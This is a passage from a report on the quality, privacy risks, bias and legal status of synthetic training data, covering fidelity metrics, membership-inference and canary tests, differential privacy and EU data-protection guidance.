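Both teams got better predictions by combining metrics. Zenith and colleagues' combined score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance. However, its most informative component came from briefly training a detector on the synthetic images and testing it on real ones, which is a short version of TSTR. Zenith and colleagues also fitted and tested the score on the same three collections, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score would work on a fourth.

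Bartkowiak and colleagues did test for this. Their combination of two metrics reached a correlation of 0.83 on the data used to fit it. They then fitted it on some families and tested it on others. With five families for fitting, the median correlation was 0.84, but across all the ways of dividing the families, 19 percent of the correlations were negative. In those cases, a developer who trusted the score would have tended to prefer the worse data. The researchers conclude that the trained model still needs a final test.

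Zenith and colleagues' results also show why a fidelity score means little by itself. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. On the vehicle images, the synthetic set scored 0.004 against the real training images, and a second set of real images from the same collection scored only 0.008. On the aircraft images, the equivalent real-to-real comparison gave 0.61 with one feature extractor and about 0.9 with another. Anyone who reports a fidelity score should therefore also report what real data gets on the same scale. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) does this by scoring the original training records as if they were synthetic.

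### The Thales experiment

*Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper by the defence company Thales about its own experiment, proposed another signal of quality, the difference between a model's scores on real and synthetic tests. The task was to detect a certain kind of object in images made from acoustic data. Thales had 1,248 real images without the object but only 28 with it, and about 2,500 synthetic images split almost equally between the two. Its engineers made the synthetic images by rendering scenes in 3D software and using a generative network to give them the style of real ones.

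They trained models on six mixtures of data and scored each on a real test set and a synthetic one. One measure was PR AUC, which shows how well a model ranks images with the object above the others. The other was the F2 score, which depends on the threshold at which the model reports an object and counts misses more heavily than false alarms:

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + false alarms + 4 × misses)

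The table shows the three main results. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Training data | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic and real | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Real only | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The synthetic test was badly misleading for the model trained only on synthetic images, which scored almost perfectly on it but had the lowest F2 score of all six models on real images. The same model had the highest PR AUC on real images, so the likely problem was its classification threshold. It ranked real images fairly well, but its validation data was entirely synthetic and couldn't show which threshold suited them. If so, setting the threshold on a small number of real examples might have removed much of the problem without any change to the training data.

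Thales argues that for good synthetic data, the difference between the real and synthetic scores should be close to zero. This is a reasonable test of whether synthetic images can replace real ones in an evaluation, but a poor guide to whether a model works, because a model that does equally badly on both also has no gap. Of the six models, the one trained on real images had the smallest PR AUC gap, 0.03, but also the lowest PR AUC on real images. The gap also depends on which model the tester uses. The same synthetic images gave a gap of 0.28 with the synthetic-trained model, so a tester who tried only the real-trained one would have missed the larger gap.

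The engineers also looked for causes. They found that the synthetic images contained less fine detail than the real ones, and that the model trained on a mixture had learned to separate real images from synthetic ones in addition to separating objects from clutter. They note that statistical differences like these don't necessarily make data bad for training.

Only 28 real images of the object were divided between training, validation and testing, so a few hits or misses could change the scores on real images considerably. The experiment is better evidence that a synthetic test can mislead than that any of these mixtures is the best. Thales calls it a proof of concept. *Synthetic data is not a shortcut* (2026), a summary by Collins, Clay and colleagues for the trade body techUK, recommends building such comparisons into routine development.

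### The case for using fidelity metrics anyway

Defenders of fidelity metrics can answer that people often have to choose between generators, and that an imperfect metric can still help. Their best evidence comes from El Emam and colleagues, who fitted three generators to each of 30 health data sets. For each data set, they ranked the generators by six metrics, including propensity MSE. They then compared those rankings with how closely the results of prediction models on synthetic data matched the results on real data. All six metrics did clearly better than chance, scoring between 384 and 409 on a test statistic for which random rankings would average 360 and perfect rankings would score 420.

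The best was the Hellinger distance. For a single column of categories, it is:

H = √(1 − Σ √(real share × synthetic share))

El Emam and colleagues used a version that compares all the columns together, after approximating the links between them with a bell-shaped distribution.

However, they trained and tested each prediction model within the same data set, either real or synthetic, and then compared the results. No model trained on synthetic records was tested on real ones. The study shows that fidelity metrics can identify the generator whose data behaves most like the real data when analysed, but it doesn't establish that they identify the best training data for real use. *Should we synthesize more than we need* nevertheless cites what is evidently this comparison as evidence that the metrics reflect performance on later tasks.

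Nanevski and colleagues provide some evidence from tests on real data that fidelity predicts usefulness. They calculated 33 metrics for 11 generators on 9 data sets, measuring usefulness by training models on synthetic data and testing them on real data (TSTR). Fidelity and usefulness tended to rise together, while privacy tended to fall. No generator was best at everything.

The metrics are also good at catching gross faults. Nanevski and colleagues dropped one generator because it mostly repeated two rows and often produced only one of the possible outcomes. A developer can find faults like these in minutes by counting categories, before training a model. Metrics can also save time in finding subtler faults. Zenith and colleagues' combined score took about six minutes to compute for one data set, while a full training run took more than 11 hours.

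Another good reason to use general metrics, given by El Emam and colleagues, is that the people who generate data often don't know how others will use it. A hospital that shares artificial records with hundreds of researchers can't run TSTR for every future study. This reason doesn't apply to the benefits office, which knows what its software has to do. Räisä and colleagues argue more generally that a proxy is only worth using when what it stands for is impractical to measure.

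### What a team without real data can compute

Every resemblance metric in this section is calculated partly from real data, such as a real share, a real average or a region that holds real records. Two of the four training arrangements test on real data, and another trains on it. An organisation with no real data can therefore compute only the score from training and testing on synthetic data. In *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of AI agents, fidelity is likewise the only property that requires real data. One of its fidelity measures checks whether real and synthetic tests rank agents in the same order, which would have exposed the reversed ranking of the chemical-drawing models.

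Fidelity can only be measured against real records. This requirement affects the two main kinds of synthetic data differently. A hospital that fits a generator to its own records can keep some back for the comparison. A supplier that fills in blank forms with invented names may never have seen a real completed form. Its strongest privacy argument is that no claimant's data went into the product, but without such data it can't measure fidelity.

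The benefits office could measure fidelity instead, because it receives real forms every day. It would need transcriptions for TSTR, but not for comparing images by FID or precision and recall. A supplier might use a public collection of handwriting, but the score would then measure how closely the rendered forms resemble that collection, which may differ from the office's forms as much as Tomoiagă and colleagues' French letters differed from accident forms.

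## Privacy attacks and bias audits on synthetic data

A supplier that has never held a claimant's record can't measure fidelity, but it can fairly say that it has no private information about claimants to leak. That claim is almost always true if the data comes from a blank form filled with invented names, but often false if it comes from a generator fitted to real records. The privacy check that many vendors rely on can miss serious leaks. Whether synthetic data removes bias also depends on what went into the generator.

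### Membership inference as a guessing game

Researchers use a game to test whether synthetic data leaks private information. Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 patient records, including Ana's. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee fits a generator to all 1,000 records. On tails, the referee replaces Ana's record with another patient's before fitting the generator. An attacker who knows Ana's details sees only the synthetic records and guesses whether her record was used to fit the generator. If the attacker beats chance over many rounds, the synthetic data is leaking information about Ana.

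One way to score the attacker is:

advantage = P(guess "in" when Ana is in) − P(guess "in" when she is out)

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attacker has an advantage of 1. Many attacks produce a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, so researchers also report the AUC, which is the probability that the attacker is more confident that Ana was included in a round with her than in a round without her. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

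A privacy attack can have low average accuracy and still reveal a serious leak. For example, an attacker might correctly identify a tenth of the patients in the data and answer "out" for everyone else, including all the outsiders. With equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, that attacker is right only 55 percent of the time, but a tenth of the patients are exposed with certainty. Researchers therefore also count how many people an attacker can identify without wrongly naming any outsiders.

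The harm from a successful guess depends on what the attacker already knew. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) simulated a study of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. The usual test picks its targets from the population the study sampled, in this case 2,172 young people with HIV. Blindly guessing that a target was in the study would be right 46 percent of the time, but the attacker would already know every target's diagnosis. An attacker who wanted to discover a diagnosis would have to start from all 322,835 young people in the city, of whom 0.3 percent were in the study, and claims of membership were much less reliable in that case. A high score on the usual test therefore proves that data leaks, but not that a stranger could use the leak to learn who has HIV.

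### Blank forms and real handwriting

The game shows why rendered forms are so much safer. A program that fills a blank form with made-up names uses no claimant's record, so it produces the same kinds of forms whichever way the coin lands, and the attacker's advantage is exactly zero. An invented claimant may share a name and birthday with a real one, but the coincidence reveals nothing about the real person.

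This works only if the program starts from a blank form. For some of the "synthetic" Thai pages in the document experiments, Pipatanakul took real pages, erased the text and redrew the same words in another typeface. The standard version kept the background and everything else that wasn't text. A scanned notice from a provincial government inviting bids, for example, still has its original scanner marks and signature. If the benefits office treated completed claim forms this way, each "synthetic" form would show a real claimant's name, income and signature.

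Pipatanakul used public documents, so the experiment didn't leak an office's files. Replacing the original text with generated content can reduce the exposure of personal information, as the paper's ethics statement reasonably says, but here the program mostly put back the original words or a translation of them.

The handwriting also came from real people. Pipatanakul built a bank of 5,953 character images, cut from a handwriting data set and photographs of study notebooks on public websites. The final Thai reader used no Thai document pages as sources, but 999 of its training pages included larger pasted pieces of real handwriting. A single letter probably reveals very little about its writer, especially when the program mixes letters from many people. A pasted phrase could reveal more, because it keeps the person's style and words. An official who sees "synthetic" in a project file would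 need to know which of these methods the supplier used.

### Why distance to the closest record is a poor test

Fitted generators carry a much larger risk. In *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) played the guessing game against a range of them and compared the results with older ways of anonymising data. They found that synthetic data either failed to stop the attacks or lost much of its usefulness. People with unusual records were the most exposed.

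Playing the game properly means fitting hundreds of generators, so many companies and researchers use a cheaper check called distance to closest record (DCR). They measure how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record, and do the same for real records that they kept out of training. They then compare the two sets of distances, usually at the 5th percentile, which marks off the closest twentieth of the records:

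pass if DCR₅(synthetic) ≥ DCR₅(held-out real)

The held-out patients can't be copies of the training patients. The reasoning is that if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-out patients are, the synthetic records aren't copies either.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning with three older generators and three public data sets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic data set passed the check and two similar distance tests. Yet in most combinations, a membership attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the unusual records they targeted, and above 0.8 for some. In one of the other two combinations, 12 percent of the data sets failed at least one test, but the attack worked just as well on those that passed.

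Yao and colleagues got similar results with diffusion models, newer generators that start from random noise and refine it step by step. All 20 synthetic data sets passed. On most of them, an attacker who saw only the synthetic data could identify more than 5 percent of the training records without wrongly flagging any other record. Some developers use the average distance as a privacy score and treat higher values as safer, but in three of the four correlations the researchers calculated, attacks succeeded more often as the distance grew. Each correlation rests on only ten data sets, so the safest conclusion is that developers can't learn anything about privacy from the score.

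The distance check failed for one person in a sample of 48,842 from the 1994 US census, the only one whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Somebody from Holland appeared in 92 percent of the synthetic data sets when that person was in the training data, and in none when the person was absent. An attacker who looked only for that country would have an advantage of 0.92. The check missed this because country is one column among 15, and the synthetic people from Holland differed from the real one in other ways and weren't the closest synthetic records to that person.

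A variant in *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) leaves out categorical columns, so a rare country of birth wouldn't affect it. The paper also includes two membership attacks, which is a sensible precaution. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which examines generators that build each new record from a few similar real ones, also warns that attacks can succeed when the distances look safe.

The distance check is still useful because it is quick and catches a generator that mostly copies its training data. The attacks also assume a strong attacker. For the older generators, Yao and colleagues' attacker knew the target's full record, had similar data to practise on, and fitted 1,000 practice generators for each target. Few real attackers would go to that trouble. But once a hospital publishes synthetic records, it can't take them back or control who attacks them in ten years.

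Pilgram and colleagues surveyed 13 privacy experts, who agreed after three rounds of anonymous scoring that nobody should report privacy using only the similarity between synthetic and real records. Pilgram and colleagues also explain that similarity can raise false alarms. For example, a synthetic patient who closely resembles a thousand real ones doesn't expose any of them.

The experts also agreed that testers should examine every record, not just those that look vulnerable. Researchers disagree about this. *ReMIA* (2026), for example, targets the most isolated record, on the assumption that it will be the easiest to attack. Yao and colleagues' results support the experts' view. When they attacked all 1,000 records in one training set, 54 had an AUC of at least 0.8 and 200 had at least 0.6. Preselecting 100 records that looked vulnerable found vulnerable people more often than chance would,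 but missed many of them.

### Text written by language models

The benefits office might ask a supplier for synthetic letters as well as forms. The supplier could fine-tune a language model on real letters from claimants, have it write new ones, and delete the originals. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether text made this way leaks information about the training data. They planted extra passages, called canaries, in a set of film reviews or news articles and fine-tuned a model on it. The model then wrote as many new texts as there were real ones. An attacker who saw only the new texts had to say which canaries the researchers had planted.

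The most successful attack used only pairs of neighbouring words. It counted how often each pair occurred in the synthetic text, estimated from the counts how likely each canary was, and compared that estimate with estimates from other models' text. Its AUC reached 0.74 for the film reviews and 0.68 for the news. The model hardly ever repeated a canary word for word. In a related test, about 30 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic text if the canary was in the training data, and 28 if it wasn't, a difference that someone reading the text for familiar phrases would miss.

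These results overstate the danger to someone who wrote a single letter, because the researchers put each canary into the training data 12 times, or 16 times in some tests, to make leaks easier to study. Withholding the model also helped a great deal. An attacker who could query the model did about as well with one or two copies of a canary as an attacker who had only the synthetic data did with 16.

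Unusual text behaved differently from unusual table records. The model memorised very strange canaries best, but it rarely wrote anything like them, so they left little trace in the synthetic text. The most detectable passages often began normally and then became odd. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, similarly tells auditors that using random gibberish as canaries can make a leaky generator look safe.

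### Differential privacy and its cost in rare cases

Differential privacy limits leaks in advance, by adding randomness while the generator learns. It guarantees that for any set of possible outputs S,

P(output in S, with Ana's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it)

The same holds with the two sides exchanged, and for every person in the data. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When ε is zero, neither Ana's record nor anyone else's affects the output, so the output contains no useful information from the data.

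The guarantee limits how often any attacker can win the guessing game. An attacker who says "in" on some share of the rounds without Ana can say it on at most e^ε times that share of the rounds with her. A matching limit applies to saying "out". Together, the two limits cap the chance of winning at e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
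| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

*Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an article from the European health-data project SYNTHIA, reports that practitioners often choose an ε between 5 and 10 to keep their data useful. At that level, the formula rules out almost nothing. But the researchers interviewed argue that converting ε to risk this way is far too pessimistic. By analysing the added randomness instead of summarising it as ε, they could prove in one setting that the highest risk from any attacker was 26 percent, where the standard method gave 99 percent. They add that practical attacks often do badly even at an ε of 100.

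Pilgram and colleagues' panel concluded that ε is not an adequate measure unless it is close to zero, and that developers should run the usual attacks on differentially private data too. Both conclusions imply that an official can learn very little from an ε of 8 in a project file. The code may also be wrong, since Stadler and colleagues found that existing implementations of differentially private generators violated the differential privacy guarantee.

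*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, on health data from Oura devices and surveys. With ε at 10, an attack did barely better than chance at detecting records that the researchers knew were easy to link to a person. However, they tested only eight records, and the attack looked for the closest synthetic record, so it might have missed a leak like the one from Holland.

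This protection reduces accuracy most for rare cases. Suppose a hospital builds its generator from counts of patients and adds random noise to each count. With a standard method and an ε of 0.1, the noise is typically about 14 patients. That makes no practical difference for a condition that affects 10,000 people, but if a condition affects ten, the noisy count could easily be zero or 25. A larger ε means less noise but a weaker privacy guarantee.

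Better engineering can shift this loss of accuracy but can't eliminate it. A generator that behaves almost identically whether or not its training data includes the only person from Holland can't reliably reproduce what is distinctive about that person. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) proposes giving unusual records less influence, which gives more protection to the people who are easiest to expose. The paper acknowledges that this may make the data less accurate for minority groups, and recommends reporting the data's usefulness for each group alongside the privacy results.

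### Whether balanced data gives balanced errors

The best argument that synthetic data can reduce bias is that developers control how much of it represents each group. If software reads one group's forms badly because it was trained on too few of them, the developer can generate more. Adding handwriting to the training data would most help claimants who don't type. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, list research using synthetic data to balance face datasets by race and to reduce unequal outcomes.

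A fitted generator has difficulty with a small group because it has to learn about that group from the same records that were too few for the original model. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested this on artificial populations whose true make-up was known, measuring how faithfully each generator reproduced the larger and the smaller group. Generators tended to reproduce a group less faithfully if it was smaller or if its characteristics were related in more complicated ways, and the two disadvantages added up. One generator handled the complicated group fairly when it had enough records, but did worse on a group that was both small and complicated than on one that was only small.

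Adding differential privacy could cause such gaps too, because the same amount of noise obscures more of a small group's signal. At a very loose ε of 100, one generator reproduced everyone almost perfectly, but its remaining errors still consistently fell on the minority. These errors were tiny, so they are a sign of the pattern rather than a harm in themselves. The experiment also measured the quality of the data, not the errors of a model trained on it. Still, it suggests that a developer who asks a fitted generator for equal numbers of records from each group may get less accurate records for the minority.

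To find out whether synthetic data reduced bias, testers would have to train one model on real data and another on synthetic data, then compare their errors on real inputs from each group. They would need to look at each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups. Suppose the real-trained model misreads 4 percent of one group's forms and 12 percent of another's, while the synthetic-trained model misreads 10 and 12 percent. The gap has shrunk from eight points to two, but only because the first group's error rate rose. The face recognition accuracy figures in an earlier section don't show whether bias fell, because they are averages over everyone in the tests.

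Removing information about a group does not reliably correct bias. Whitney and Norman cite a study of face recognition in which hiding race from the model had no notable effect on its accuracy for under-represented groups.

### Whose handwriting gets into the data

For the benefits office, the important groups include older people, people with a tremor and people who learned to write in another script. A developer could label some invented claimants as 90 years old, but their handwriting would only reflect the developer's idea of how a 90-year-old writes. If the program that generated the training forms also generated the test forms, the software might score equally well for every age and still fail on forms from real pensioners.

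Real handwriting samples help, but the way developers select them can leave people out. Pipatanakul's software began with 5.7 million possible characters from real handwriting. It kept those that a trained classifier or a commercial text reader could match to the correct letter, then had a language model check a sample of them. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it also discards letters that machines find hard to read, and people with shaky or unfamiliar handwriting probably write more of those. The paper doesn't measure whether the filter affected some writers more than others.

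The program then chose each letter separately, so a single page could mix letters from different writers. A person's tremor affects every letter they write, but in these pages it could appear only in scattered letters. A handwriting reader trained on them would have little training on full pages of shaky writing.

We can't tell from the test data how much this matters, because Pipatanakul sorted the pages only by legibility. The final reader did better on pages chosen as easy to read, with a median error rate of 14.18 percent. A page counted as easy if two commercial systems largely agreed on what it said, so people whose writing is hard for machines to read were less likely to be in that set. To audit for bias, the testers would need writers willing to give their age, any disability that affects their writing, and the script they learned first.

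### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman use "diversity-washing" to mean making a data set look superficially more representative, so that it seems to answer a valid criticism. Their main example comes from their own experience, as one of them had built two data sets to evaluate face recognition systems. Sellers of these systems often quote accuracy measured under ideal conditions.

The first data set was partly synthetic and used CASIA-WebFace, the collection of celebrity photographs also used in the face experiments. The evaluator chose a photograph, assembled a "digital lineup" of similar-looking people, and progressively degraded the original to imitate surveillance footage. The systems then had to pick the right person. Whitney and Norman point out that this degradation may not affect everyone equally. For instance, turning pictures black and white could change how a system handles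 different skin tones.

For the second data set, the evaluator used commercial software from Synthesis AI to render faces that the original collection lacked. The software let its user set age, race, gender, hair and lighting. When the evaluator had it choose race at random, the faces were mostly white, though the set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. The software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. It did not warn the user or suggest more realistic proportions.

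Whitney and Norman make a similar criticism of Microsoft's 100,000 rendered faces. Only 30 of the 511 head scans behind them were of Black men, and several other groups, including Black women, had even fewer. Whitney and Norman argue that the program can produce any number of faces from these groups, but all the variety must come from altering a few people's scans. Microsoft's researchers also published little about how they chose hair and clothing, which can carry cultural meaning.

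Whitney and Norman's criticism of the data is convincing, but it doesn't show that the resulting models are biased. They report no error rates for any group, and the Synthesis AI example concerns one product and one request. Having few scans of a group also probably matters less for finding the corners of a mouth than for telling two members of that group apart.

Their first example does support the narrower claim that a synthetic test set can look balanced while leaving out the people a bias review most needs to cover. A test with no Black women can't detect errors on Black women. Here the evaluator noticed the problem by looking carefully at the faces. It would be harder to notice that 10,000 rendered claim forms include nobody with Parkinson's disease, because a form doesn't show who is missing.

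### Circumventing consent

Whitney and Norman's second argument is about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The US has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC polices data collection through its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters, even if the company didn't mean to. Collecting photographs for one purpose and training a model on them for another can be deceptive.

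In settlements of such cases, the FTC has made companies delete both the data and the models they trained on it. Whitney and Norman cite the photo app Everalbum and the doorbell company Ring as examples. They consider model deletion a stronger deterrent than a modest fine, because a model can be a technology company's most valuable asset.

Synthetic data could weaken the deterrent in two ways. If a company trains on rendered faces, it has collected no photographs from the public, so the FTC has no broken promise to act on. If the company uses a generator trained on improperly collected photographs, the link to the people photographed still exists but may be very hard to trace. Tracing it would require records of which photographs went into which generator and which models later trained on that generator's output. Many companies don't keep such records, and the FTC would struggle to verify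 that a company had deleted everything.

Whitney and Norman test the argument on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system falsely flagged some shoppers as likely criminals, with errors that fell more heavily on certain groups. Rite Aid had trained the system on camera footage of customers who had not consented. Whitney and Norman ask what would have happened if it had used synthetic faces instead. The FTC could not then have objected to how Rite Aid collected its training data, and would have had to rely entirely on showing that the system's use was unfair, a newer and less certain approach. The FTC did succeed with that approach, but Rite Aid had failed to carry out even basic risk assessments and had violated an earlier settlement, so the FTC might not succeed in a less blatant case.

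This is a plausible account of how synthetic data could remove one of the grounds for enforcement, but the crucial step is hypothetical, because neither Rite Aid nor any other company they discuss switched to synthetic data to avoid asking for consent. The case can also support the opposite conclusion. The FTC's unfairness claim concerned what the system did to shoppers, so the FTC could have made it whatever data the system had learned from. Consent to training wouldn't have protected those shoppers, since a system trained on lawfully obtained photographs of volunteers could have produced the same false accusations.

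Synthetic data can be made with consent. Microsoft's rendered faces are based on head scans of 511 people who had consented. Whitney and Norman accept that responsibly made synthetic data can help. They suggest that groups poorly represented in existing data could create synthetic data about themselves, and they want developers to document where each data set came from. The benefits office could ask people with tremors to help design the handwriting samples, and could keep a record of whose writing the supplier used.

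## What the law and regulators require when training data are synthetic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when somebody processes personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Processing includes collecting, storing or reading such data. The UK has a very similar law. Neither exempts systems trained on synthetic data, so the benefits office can't determine its duties from the training data alone. It has to check whether anyone processes personal data while the supplier builds the generator, trains the software and tests it, and again when the office starts using it. If the supplier uses only blank forms and invented claimants, it's possible that nobody processes personal data until the software reads its first real form.

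### Building the generator

A supplier that fills blank forms with made-up names processes no personal data at this stage, so it has no GDPR duties. This is a good reason to prefer rendered forms.

Handwriting samples can make those duties apply again. In the Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a candidate's written exam answers as the candidate's personal data, and a form filled in by a named volunteer is similar. If the supplier also records that the volunteer has Parkinson's disease, it holds health data, one of the "special categories" for which Article 9 of the GDPR requires an extra justification, such as explicit consent. A supplier can meet these duties fairly easily, but the official could no longer truthfully write that the project used no personal data.

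Fitting a generator requires real records. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation. The draft treats turning personal data into anonymous data as processing in itself. A hospital that fits a generator to patients' records therefore needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, even if the output identifies nobody. The EDPB presumes that the hospital can rely on its existing justification if the work is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. A hospital that wanted to sell artificial records to software companies would probably need a new justification.

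The hospital must also tell patients that it will use their data to make synthetic data, and document how it tested the result. It will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for this step, because Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of health data.

Claim forms may still be personal data for the supplier after the office removes the names. Suppose the office sends its supplier old forms without the names, and the supplier fits a generator to them on the office's instructions. Although the supplier may be unable to identify anyone, the EDPB treats data as personal for a contractor if it is personal for the client, because otherwise organisations could escape the law by outsourcing. The draft contrasts this with an independent research institute that receives excerpts from patient records and decides for itself what to do with them. The institute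 can judge the data by its own ability to identify people.

### Training, and whether synthetic records are personal data

Training on rendered forms involves no personal data unless the forms contain real handwriting. Training on a fitted generator's output is harder to classify, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data and lawyers disagree about when synthetic records are anonymous.

Under the legal test, information is personal data if it relates to a person and someone could identify that person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. Data are anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero.

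In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice explained that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court accepted that such comments could be personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to people, but not for a recipient that couldn't. But it also held that the agency should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data in the agency's hands when it collected them.

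The ruling helps a hospital that wants to share synthetic records with outside researchers, because the researchers' position now counts, but the hospital still has its own duties to patients. The case concerned real comments with the names removed, so lawyers who apply the ruling to synthetic data are arguing by analogy.

The EDPB's draft guidelines break the test for anonymity into three criteria. Data passes if it contains no unique combination of details relating to one individual, nobody can link it to other records about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone from it. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis.

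The EDPB mentions synthetic data and AI models under the inference criterion. One way to check this criterion is to produce the data twice, with and without a particular person's record, and see whether an inference works only when the record is included. This is essentially the coin-toss game that privacy researchers play with Ana's hospital record. The synthetic census that revealed the only person from Holland would do badly on this check, but the EDPB also requires that the inference could affect the person's rights or interests. Learning that someone took part in a study of people with HIV clearly would affect them, while learning that someone answered a census in 1994 might not.

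Data can reveal general patterns about people and still be anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses this against a new applicant who was never in the records. The bank's conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the loan records remain anonymous.

Under the draft's stricter test, a data set is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If one patient remains identifiable, the hospital must treat the whole set as personal data unless it handles that patient's record separately. An average privacy score can't show that a data set meets this test.

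### The argument for lighter treatment

*Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?* (Mitchell and Redrup Hill, 2023) makes a careful case for a more relaxed approach. The UK's medicines regulator, which itself produces synthetic patient data, commissioned the report, which was written for the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank. The report found that data-protection authorities tended towards an "orthodox" position, presuming that a generator trained on personal data, and its output, were also personal data until someone could confidently show otherwise.

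Mitchell and Redrup Hill object to this presumption on practical grounds. Developers may respond by adding so much noise that the data become useless, or by withholding the data from researchers who could benefit from them. Proving anonymity takes time and expertise that small teams lack. If the output counts as personal data, some legal rights also make little sense. Patients have a right to correct inaccuracies in their records, but an artificial patient's record isn't clearly about anyone. A generator may also produce, by coincidence, a record that matches a real person who was never in the training data. They suggest that data-protection law may be the wrong tool for that kind of risk.

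One proposal is for regulators to consider presuming that some forms of synthetic data are not personal, based on the developer's assessment of the risk. *Synthetic data in medicine* (2025) similarly proposes different rules for fully synthetic, partially synthetic and hybrid data. The distinction is sensible because the label "synthetic" covers very different kinds of data. The ICO, for example, describes a partially synthetic hospital data set with artificial locations and admission times but the real causes of admission.

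*Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare* (Vallevik, Befring and colleagues, 2025) combines legal analysis with simulated attacks on synthetic data the researchers generated. They concluded that synthetic data is likely to be anonymous, depending on certain factors, but that the law doesn't make clear how much risk counts as "reasonably likely". In an interview for SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, Vallevik proposed judging the risk by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort, and the researchers argued that synthetic data only has to be "anonymous enough".

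That is a fair description of the legal standard, which has never required perfect anonymity. But the EDPB cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. The two positions overlap, because Vallevik uses "motivation" partly to mean the value of the data to an attacker, and the EDPB also allows an organisation to weigh that value against the cost and the risk of getting caught. They differ when an organisation's main argument is that nobody would try to identify people in the data.

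Both approaches depend heavily on the setting. The ICO accepts weaker protection for synthetic data in a secure research facility than for data released publicly. The EDPB doesn't treat a contract that forbids researchers to identify anyone as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, worries more about organisations escaping the law by claiming that their data are anonymous. *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a Swedish summary from Lawgent, which published Korff's essay, gives his main conclusions. Korff thinks that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions. He welcomes the withdrawal of the European Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He argues that if one succeeded, it would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU.

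The risk-based writers read the current test more accurately, since both the court and the EDPB now look at who holds the data and what they could realistically do with it. Their approach still depends on good evidence about the risk, and the distance checks that many developers offer are poor evidence. Korff's warning applies best to organisations that claim anonymity without testing it.

The benefits office would still need a DPIA when it starts reading claims under either side's argument. Mitchell and Redrup Hill, who want lighter classification, also recommend that developers and users keep following DPIA best practice. They cite scholars who would narrow the definition of personal data but regulate algorithms directly, to cover group harms that privacy law misses. Bias reviews would matter more under that approach.

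Even if a supplier's own training data are synthetic, its pretrained base model may have been trained on personal data. Opinion 28/2024 on AI models (EDPB, 2024) does not presume that such models are anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The supplier's use of synthetic data does not show that the base model meets this condition.

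### Regulators' encouragement of synthetic data

A supplier can fairly point out that regulators want organisations to use synthetic data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, are aimed at private companies that gather training data from the internet. The EDPB wants these companies to consider synthetic data before they collect any personal data and, after collection, to replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data for "testing, analysis, or training purposes" where feasible. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

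The EDPB draft's mention of testing is the strongest official support for synthetic tests in these documents. But the EDPB aims to reduce how much personal data companies hold, and the draft doesn't address whether a synthetic test would show how well a form reader reads real handwriting.

The ICO also recommends synthetic data to organisations that can't share personal information or don't need to. But it cautions that a generator fitted to real data carries over that data's biases, and that an organisation using the output for decisions with legal or health consequences must assess and mitigate them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, sees synthetic data as a way to build privacy into a system from the start, but expects a privacy assessment of the output first.

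All three bodies therefore support the supplier's decision to render its training forms, but not the official's decision to skip the later checks.

### Testing

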